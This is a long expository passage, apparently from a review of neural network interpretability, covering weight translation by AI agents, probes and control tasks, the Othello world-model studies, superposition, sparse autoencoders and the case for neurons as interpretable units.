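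Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar limit when Claude Opus 5.5 tried to interpret image classifiers. One classifier sorted pictures into the ten classes of a famous dataset, four of them vehicles and six animals, but Ahmed had renumbered its outputs. Claude correctly worked out from the weights which four outputs belonged together, but named them according to the dataset's usual order, so it labelled the automobile and truck outputs "deer" and "horse". Another classifier sorted satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude said this classifier recognised animals and called its output for trees "frog".

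AI agents do far better at translating a network when it was written as a program. Goworek and colleagues had Astra write a Breakout network from the game's rules and source code. They then asked two agents, one running Astra and the other Claude Opus 5.5, to translate its weights into Python without running the network or the game. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. According to both, two neurons register the ball's direction, four compute the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle to that column. Neither agent found any connection to the bricks, so anyone with this description knows, without running anything, that removing a brick will not change the network's next move.

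This result refutes the second premise as a claim about every reader and every network. It is less clear how far the result extends to networks that learn from data. In a Breakout network that Astra wrote for the MIT study, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, whereas training leaves nearly all of them nonzero. Larger networks are also harder for machines to read. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) mentions tests by Liu and Yang in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably and did worse at 3,457. In a larger study, *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) let Astra write analysis programs and run the network up to 50 times in each attempt. Astra passed all 448 tests that can be answered from the weights alone, such as finding a network's highest possible output. It passed 514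 of the 742 tests whose answers depended on how a network treats real data that Astra did not have, such as photographs. The weights determine a network's output for every possible input, but not which of those inputs are photographs of trees.

Lillicrap and Kording suggested a demanding test for a compact account of how trained networks work, which is whether people can use it to construct a powerful network without training. Astra can do this for Breakout, where a few rules are enough to play well. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, its networks averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network and 82% for a simple method that compares each image with the average image of each digit.

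None of this counts against the first premise. Where the machines succeeded, they produced a shorter description, such as a Python program, that a person can use too. The argument still supports the narrower conclusion that the weights of a large network that has learned from data do not give a person understanding until a person or machine has worked out a usable description from them.

### Kinds of opacity and transparency

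Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process essentially opaque to someone at a given time if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know everything relevant about it. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes how Humphreys later extended the idea to neural networks. The definition depends on the reader, so the same list of weights can be opaque to a person but not to Astra. It also depends on what counts as relevant. If every multiplication is relevant, a model with eight billion weights will always be opaque to people. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, count only patterns that underlie the system's behaviour and bear on what the person wants to know. By that standard, research can make a model less opaque.

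*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises two other ways to divide up what there is to know about a system. Kathleen Creel separates knowing how an algorithm works as a whole (functional transparency), how code carries it out (structural transparency) and how a program ran on a particular occasion (run transparency). Florian Boge separates opacity about *how* a network learns from opacity about *what* it learns. David Marr's *Vision* (1982) has an older scheme, which separates what a system computes and why (the computational level), the representations and steps it uses (the algorithmic level) and the physical machinery (the implementational level). A cash register, for example, adds up prices, perhaps by adding digits column by column and carrying, and its machinery may be cogs or transistors.

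The Whac-A-Mole network shows how these terms differ. It has 500 inputs, two layers of 32 neurons and five possible actions, and the researchers who trained it have the game, the code and every weight.

| Term | What a person needs to know or be able to do | The Whac-A-Mole network |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (Lipton) | Work through every calculation in a reasonable time | Just about possible. If ten inputs are not zero, one move takes about 1,500 small calculations |
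| Decomposability (Lipton) | Give each input, weight and calculation an intuitive meaning | Possible for the inputs, which stand for objects in cells, but not for the 64 neurons |
| Functional transparency (Creel) | How the algorithm works as a whole | Missing. The weights come with no account of how the network chooses between two moles |
| Structural transparency (Creel) | How the code carries out the algorithm | Present for the training program, missing for the strategy that the network learned |
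| Run transparency (Creel) | What happened on a particular occasion, including the input and hardware | Present, since a computer can record every activation |
| How the network learns (Boge) | How training turned the data into this network | Partly missing. An earlier network used only six of the nine holes, and the training code does not explain why |
| What the network learns (Boge) | Which patterns in the world the network has picked up | Partly present. The first layer shows where the holes are |
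| Computational level (Marr) | What the network computes and why | Largely present, since the researchers chose the game and the rewards |
| Algorithmic level (Marr) | Which representations and steps it uses | Missing |
| Implementational level (Marr) | What physically carries out the steps | Present |

People have Marr's top and bottom levels but lack the middle, algorithmic one. They lack Creel's functional transparency about the learned strategy for the same reason. The weights specify an algorithm in the literal sense, but it consists of multiplications and additions and has no reference to moles. Simulating the network doesn't help much. A person could spend an afternoon calculating that it moves left in a certain position and still not know whether it would move left if a bad mole appeared in the next hole.

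### The microprocessor experiment

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether recording everything and applying standard statistical methods could fill in the middle level. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, because engineers already understand it at every level, from the flow of logic down to its 3,510 transistors. They simulated the chip running three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the transistors with the methods neuroscientists use on brain cells.

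In one analysis, Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling certain transistors stopped only one of the three games from starting. A researcher who saw this in a brain might conclude that certain cells were specific to one game, such as Donkey Kong. But the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the screen, although the chip contains no brightness detectors. They concluded that the methods had found real structure in the data but had not revealed how the chip processes information.

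The experiment shows that the methods failed, not that neural networks are beyond understanding, since people do understand this chip. Donkey Kong and Space Invaders differ in their code, which the chip reads from outside, so the difference can't be found in the transistors. A trained network, by contrast, holds what it has learned in its own weights, which could contain a part that serves a single behaviour.

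The warning about disabling parts does apply to neural networks. A researcher who deleted the second neuron of the two-neuron network and tried only (5, 3) and (3, 5) would see a change only for (3, 5), and might call it the neuron for that input, although it matters whenever *y* is larger than *x*. Jonas and Kording could recognise such mistakes because they knew the right answer, which researchers rarely do for a trained network. Goworek and colleagues suggest using networks written by language models, with a description of every neuron, as test cases, though it remains to be shown that methods that work on them also work on trained networks.

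### Explaining the system as a whole

Kästner and Crook believe the missing knowledge concerns a system's functional organisation, meaning the parts that matter to its behaviour and how they work together. They criticise what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop many separate explanation methods and match each to a particular user and situation. This strategy may give a useful answer to someone whose loan application was rejected. But they argue that no number of such answers adds up to an account of how the system works, so the answers give little help in predicting what it will do in a new situation.

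Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had given no reason to expect this. A method that highlights the most influential part of the image would correctly point to the label, but it wouldn't explain why the label outweighs the apple. Researchers who studied the model's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding makes the error easy to explain and predicts similar errors with other labels. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine the same weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

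They want what they call "holistic" explanations, which they distinguish from what the field calls global explanations. A chart of how a model's output changes on average with one input is global because it describes the whole model rather than a single answer, but it reveals almost nothing about how the model is organised. To find that organisation, they recommend studying large networks as biologists study organisms: looking for patterns, dividing the system into functions, locating the parts that perform them and checking the result by experiment. They acknowledge that this takes far more time and labour than applying a ready-made method.

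The CLIP example supports the conclusion that partial knowledge of a system's organisation can be useful, which is weaker than the conclusion drawn from it. Nobody had a holistic explanation of CLIP, but one fact about some of its neurons was enough to explain the mistake and predict others like it. The case for pursuing a holistic explanation is that nobody can tell in advance which part of the organisation the next failure will involve.

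## When a pattern inside a network stands for a concept

A researcher might find a pattern of activations in a language model that is strong whenever the prompt is about France and weak otherwise. It is tempting to conclude that the pattern means France. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle and France its content, and, as Williams and colleagues note, they have long disagreed about what ties one to the other. Machine-learning researchers often call any activation between input and output a "representation", so on their usage there is little to prove. A stricter standard comes from Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, who drew three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science:

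- *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the pattern can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition, but each rules out something the other two would allow.

Information has a technical meaning here. It is the amount of uncertainty about the property that disappears once someone knows the activations:

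information = H(property) − H(property, given the activations)

where H measures uncertainty in bits. If half of the test prompts are about France, the uncertainty at the start is 1 bit. A pattern that separates the two halves perfectly removes all of it, and a pattern that is right for 90% of the prompts in each half removes about 0.53 bits. Without this condition, a pattern that marks the prompt as a question might count as meaning France, because deleting it would ruin the model's answers about France. It would ruin the answers about Peru as well.

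Activations very often carry information that the network doesn't use. The activations for "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" probably carry information about whether the title has an odd number of letters, because the tokens determine this. If no later computation depends on that information, it can't help explain why the model answered "Charles". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the same point with a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but a driver's route doesn't depend on the ink.

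The possibility of error matters because people usually want an explanation when something has gone wrong. Suppose the France pattern is also strong for a prompt about Quebec, and the model names Paris as the capital. The obvious explanation is that the model represented Quebec as France, which requires that the pattern can mean France even when the prompt is about somewhere else. If the pattern could never be wrong, it would have to mean "France or Quebec", and its presence here would not be a mistake. Some accounts of information don't allow for such errors. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so.

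Yetman leaves this condition out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain success and failure. A map that gets only the highways right still works for a driver who stays on them, and a driver who holds an accurate map upside down will keep getting lost. These cases show that an error in a representation need not lead to an error in behaviour. But they don't show that something could be a map and be incapable of error, since the first map is a good example only because it gets the side streets wrong.

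### Probes and control tasks

Researchers usually look for information in a network by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input and predicts a property that people have labelled. For the concept of France, a researcher would run a few thousand prompts through the model, record the residual stream at one layer and label each recording "France" or "other". The simplest probe is a linear model, which predicts "France" if a weighted sum of the recorded activations, plus a constant, is above zero. Training adjusts the probe's weights but not the model's. The researcher then tests the probe on new prompts.

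Harding shows that if a probe's error on new inputs is low enough, the pattern must carry at least a certain amount of information about the concept. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because no part of the model receives the probe's output. It also doesn't show that the pattern can be wrong, since a wrong prediction may come from a flaw in the probe.

Even the claim about information can be weaker than it looks. If activations preserve each word's identity, a flexible probe can memorise that "Paris", "Lyon" and "Provence" all go with "France", whether or not the model has grouped them. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label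 from the same 45, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these labels from text, so a probe can predict them only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

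The larger probe is not meaningfully better at the real task, and it learns random labels almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore poor evidence that ELMo sorts words by part of speech. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

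Control tasks have problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives each word one fixed label, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the random task doesn't look much like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that probes did much worse on random labels when the model's weights were also random, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. Low selectivity is still a good reason to distrust a probe, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still presents control tasks as the baseline. But high selectivity doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found.

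### Starting from a concept that people chose

Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, partly test whether a network uses a concept. To find out whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The concept vector is the direction from the random pictures' activations towards the striped ones'. The researcher then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's zebra score for each zebra picture. If the step would raise it for 90 pictures out of 100, stripes get a score of 0.9. Repeating the procedure with random pictures instead of striped ones shows how high a score chance alone can produce.

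Because the method relies on gradients, it measures only the effects of small changes. It also finds a direction for any two sets of pictures that a linear classifier can separate. If most of the striped pictures show animals on grass, the direction will partly represent grass.

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, has the concepts built in. A network for identifying birds might first predict wing colour, beak shape and other features, then choose a species from those predictions alone. If the predicted wing colour is wrong, someone can correct it and see whether the species changes. The network uses its concept scores by design, but training can also push other information into them, so the "wing colour" score may depend partly on the bird's surroundings. People have to choose and label the concepts in advance, and the method doesn't explain networks built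 without them.

Both methods can only test for concepts on the researcher's list. If a network recognised birds by something nobody had thought to name, the researcher would get reasonable scores for stripes and beaks and might never discover it.

### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, such as "E3", and no board or rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained without any games that started with one of the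 four possible opening moves did almost as well (0.02%), so it can't simply have memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to identify whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least a fifth of the squares wrong at every layer, which was only slightly better than they did on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer did far better, and the researchers concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear.

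In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but relabeled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
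| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the gap. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when *m* × *t* = +1. A linear probe given both numbers computes a score *am* + *bt* + *c*, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores of the two kinds of black disc, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be positive. The scores of the two kinds of white disc, (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), also add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be negative. No linear probe can therefore separate black discs from white ones using *m* and *t*, but a probe with a hidden layer can, because it can compute *m* × *t*.

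Both teams tested whether the network uses its internal representation of the board by editing that representation. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edits. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce (0.06 errors against 2.59). Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors.

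These experiments are good evidence for the two conditions that probes leave open. Later computation uses the pattern, since the predicted moves follow the edited board. The pattern can also be wrong, since the network follows the edited board even though it no longer matches the game in the prompt. Showing that the network's ordinary mistakes arise this way would take further work.

But the edits could not have settled whether the network's concept was colour or ownership. On any given turn, changing a disc from black to white is the same edit as changing it from mine to yours (or the reverse), so the first team's successful intervention fits both readings. Two other findings favour "mine" and "yours". A much simpler probe can read them, and some attention heads draw only on one player's moves.

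Nanda and colleagues treat the case as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". Nothing was wrong with the original measurements, and still no one has found a linear way to read black and white from this network. But that result concerns only one pair of human categories. A simple probe may fail because the researcher chose the wrong concept. Ownership makes sense in hindsight, because the rules are the same for both players, and a network that tracks "mine" and "yours" needs only one version of them.

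From about the middle of the game, the network often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the full board. Editing this internal board still changed the network's moves, so it may combine the board with a shortcut that works when few squares are empty. The network also tracks which discs the latest move flipped, a concept that was not among the original labels. Other models seem to learn similar boards. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found closely matching board features in seven language models trained on the game.

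### Directions and curves

The Othello result became early evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in the space of activations. If a network represents France as a direction, a linear probe can find that direction, and adding a multiple of it to the activations should make the model behave as if the prompt were more about France. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are.

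The strong version is almost certainly false. Studies that Lee and colleagues review found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles, and numbers arranged in spirals. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because it only covers "some" features. Results also vary between relations. In two language models, a linear formula could convert a country's activations into its capital's, but researchers found no such formula for companies and their chief executives, apparently because the training text mentions those pairs together less often. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name the model, the place in the network, the feature and the test data, and to specify whether it is about the information the network contains or the information it uses.

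A linear probe can succeed even when the representation is curved. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. To do this, the model has to keep count of the characters in the current line. A linear probe accounted for 98.5% of the variation in this count. Yet when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve that takes up about six dimensions. Similarly, each step of a spiral staircase adds the same height, so height alone gives the number of steps climbed even though the stairs curve.

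The curve keeps neighbouring counts far enough apart, which a single line would not, and takes up less space than 150 separate directions would. It matters because the model uses it to detect when the end of a line is near. Attention heads rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up with a similar curve for the line width. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried probes and made little progress. In hindsight, they had been probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, much as happened with Othello.

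*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) builds on a finding about how an 8-billion-weight Llama model answers questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The model uses circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, as it does for ordinary addition, rather than the circle with 12 positions one might expect. On a circle of period 10, each number *v* sits at the angle 2π*v*/10, so 4 and 14 share a position. The model adds 6 for June to 4 and gets 10, for October. It was always right when the total was 12 or less, but was right only 36.3% of the time over all totals up to 96.

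Todd and colleagues trained the model to bring its activations for the month and the number being added closer to perfect circles, without grading its answers. Its accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about the same as with ordinary training on correct answers (71.9%). When the researchers copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes outside the circles, so it isn't strong evidence that the model uses them, though the original circles may still play a part in the calculation.

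## Neurons, directions and the search for parts with a single meaning

A probe looks for one concept that a researcher already has in mind. To translate a whole network, researchers also need parts that are simple enough to label and that together cover what the network does. Neurons are the obvious candidates, because the network computes each neuron's activation separately. The main alternative is directions, each of which can involve many neurons. Much of the field moved from neurons to directions in the early 2020s, and in late 2026 several groups argued for moving back.

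### Neurons with several jobs

The case for neurons as meaningful parts began with InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that many of its neurons, and the connections between them, were understandable. They could trace how the network built a circle detector from curve detectors, a dog-head detector from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car detector from detectors for wheels and windows. Other neurons were harder to explain. The best-known one responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

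A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is polysemantic. Such neurons make mechanisms harder to trace. If a neuron that responds to both cats and cars has a high activation, and a later neuron has a large weight on it, a researcher cannot tell from the activation and the weight alone whether the later neuron is responding to a cat or a car.

Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had a person rate the neurons of a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

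### How two numbers can store three features

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of the idea, uses the example of a network with 1,000 neurons. If each neuron represented one concept, the network could store at most 1,000 concepts, far fewer than the world contains.

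Elhage, Hume and colleagues worked out the theory in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In one of the simplest cases, a network has three features, A, B and C, but only two numbers to store them in. It gives each feature a direction, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store several features at once, the network adds their numbers together. To check for a feature, it multiplies the stored numbers by that feature's numbers, entry by entry, and adds up the products. If only A is present, checking for A gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. Checking for B gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, although B is absent. This overlap is the cosine of the 120-degree angle between the two features' directions, and a cut-off at zero removes it because it is negative.

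| Features present | Stored numbers | Checks for A, B, C | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly for one feature at a time. With two it recovers only half of each, and with all three it recovers nothing. Whether this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, the network misreads only about one in 100 of the inputs that contain any of them. If each is present half the time, it misreads half of all inputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues saw the same pattern in small networks trained to compress and restore artificial features. The networks stored only the most important features and ignored the rest when features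 were common, but stored more features than they had dimensions when features were rare, sometimes in this triangular arrangement.

If the two stored numbers are the activations of two neurons, the first is positive for A and negative for both B and C, while the second is positive for B and negative for C. Neither neuron represents a single feature, but each of the three directions represents one. In a larger network with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the stream could hold far more than 4,096 features with little interference.

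Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is something researchers observe, while superposition is one explanation of it. Suppose a network stores two features in two neurons, as the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Because these directions are at an angle to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the directions are perpendicular to each other and there are no more features than neurons, so the network is not using superposition.

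### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they mean. The standard tool became the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It works in four steps:

1. A researcher runs a large amount of text through the model and records the activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Each recording is a list of numbers, *x*.
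2. The encoder turns *x* into a much longer list, *f*, with one activation for each feature in the dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the formula as *f* = *g*(*W*(*x* − *b*₁) + *b*₂), where *W*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ contain weights and *g* is traditionally the cut-off at zero.
3. The decoder tries to rebuild *x* from the features. Each feature has a direction, *d*, and the reconstruction is x̂ = *b*₁ + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ.
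4. Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*x* − x̂‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first part of the loss is the squared difference between the original activations and the reconstruction. The second part is a penalty for using features, and the researcher sets its weight, *λ*. Every direction has a length of 1, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the feature activations tiny and the directions very long.

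The penalty pushes the autoencoder towards features like A, B and C. Suppose the stored numbers are (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains the direction B can rebuild them with one feature at a strength of 1, for a penalty of *λ*. A dictionary with a separate direction for each end of each neuron's range needs two features, at strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37*λ*. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss is lower for the dictionary that contains B.

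The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong features are. If a feature's true strength is 1 and the autoencoder estimates it as *f*, the loss for that feature is (1 − *f*)² + *λf*, which is lowest at *f* = 1 − *λ*/2. With *λ* at 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. Some later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

Training produces features without names. To label a feature, a person or a language model reads the passages where the feature is most active and proposes a description, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge". Another language model then uses the description to predict the feature's activation in new passages. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the better the label. This tests only how well the label describes what activates the feature. To find out what the feature does, researchers increase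 or decrease its activation and see how the output of the model being studied changes.

Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. On the scale where the median neuron had scored 0, the median feature scored 12. Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. One feature was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it. When they fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that autoencoders could also split some polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, an image model, into cleaner features.

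### Problems with learned dictionaries

The features the method finds depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while a larger one had three, each for a different kind of base64 text. This is called feature splitting. It means the method doesn't determine how many features the network has, although it is fine to have both a broad concept and several narrow ones.

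Another problem is absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs where both apply. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions, and both apply to the word "short". Using two features incurs a sparsity penalty of 2*λ*, while a single feature for "short" that points between the two directions incurs only √2*λ*, or about 1.41*λ*. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn a feature that is active for words starting with S, except for "short" and perhaps a few others. The label "starts with S" would be wrong for those exceptions.

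Features can also differ from one autoencoder training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from a Llama 3 model, changing only the random starting weights, and found that just 30% of the features were shared. This suggests that features are not simply the parts of the model, because two runs should then find mostly the same ones.

Autoencoders also reconstruct a model's activations incompletely. When Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) replaced activations in GPT-4 with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Arora and colleagues point out that the missing part appears in explanations as an error term that nobody can interpret. A plausible label is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, because dictionary methods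 can produce features that people can label even from networks with random weights.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team tried to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways that did not appear in the training examples. A simple linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect. Classifiers that used a small number of autoencoder features did worse, particularly on the unfamiliar disguises. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Arora and colleagues note that supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, have often outperformed dictionaries elsewhere.

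The comparison somewhat favoured the probe, because a probe is trained to find one concept that someone has already labelled. A dictionary could still be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. But if the autoencoder had isolated the model's own concept of a harmful request, a few features should have been enough to detect such requests. The result is therefore evidence against the features themselves as well as against using them for detection.

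Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how the DeepMind team then turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had mainly aimed to break models down fully into interpretable components. Neither team argued that neurons had been the right units of analysis.

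### Rereading the image model

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, argued in his October essay that the field, including himself, misread the evidence for superposition. For example, he now believes that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

Another example is the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, where information about cars seemed to spread from a car neuron into a set of dog neurons. *Zoom In* suggested that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it. In terms of the triangle, storing A is useful only if the network checks for A at some point. Cammarata adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

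In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. This does not necessarily contradict him, because a dictionary can also split a coherent concept, as it did with base64. If an autoencoder divided a V-shape detector into cats and cars, that would not show that the network had grouped them arbitrarily.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining the network. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were interpretable. He kept the size and training data the same but added improvements to the architecture that other engineers had designed to help deep layers learn. He finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new version of that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated things because they lack space, the smallest networks should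 do it most, but their neurons had broader meanings instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network has several more specific ones.

This is a real test because the two explanations predict different results. But it depends on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret, and an image classifier has far fewer things to represent than a language model. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary evidence from another image network, AlexNet, where explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could reply that it has the same design faults, but testing this would require retraining AlexNet.

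### Neurons in current language models

Neurons in current language models usually don't have a simple cut-off at zero, so their activations can be negative as well as positive. A neuron with a negative activation subtracts its outgoing weights from the residual stream instead of adding them. Researchers therefore often label the two signs separately and call each one a pole.

From preliminary audits of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the other 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

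He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its meaning step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would probably think that "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

The danger is that an imaginative person can find a chain of associations between almost any two concepts. Cammarata answers that he has watched neurons grow during training. A stricter test would be to show people a neuron early in training and ask them to pick its later meanings from a list that also included other neurons' meanings. If neurons combine concepts arbitrarily, people should do no better than chance.

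*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, tested neurons in a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The feedforward blocks of this mixture-of-experts model contain many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter at any one time. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts to zero. The model's loss, which measures how little probability it gives to the correct next token, rose by only 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2, this rise would have lowered the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

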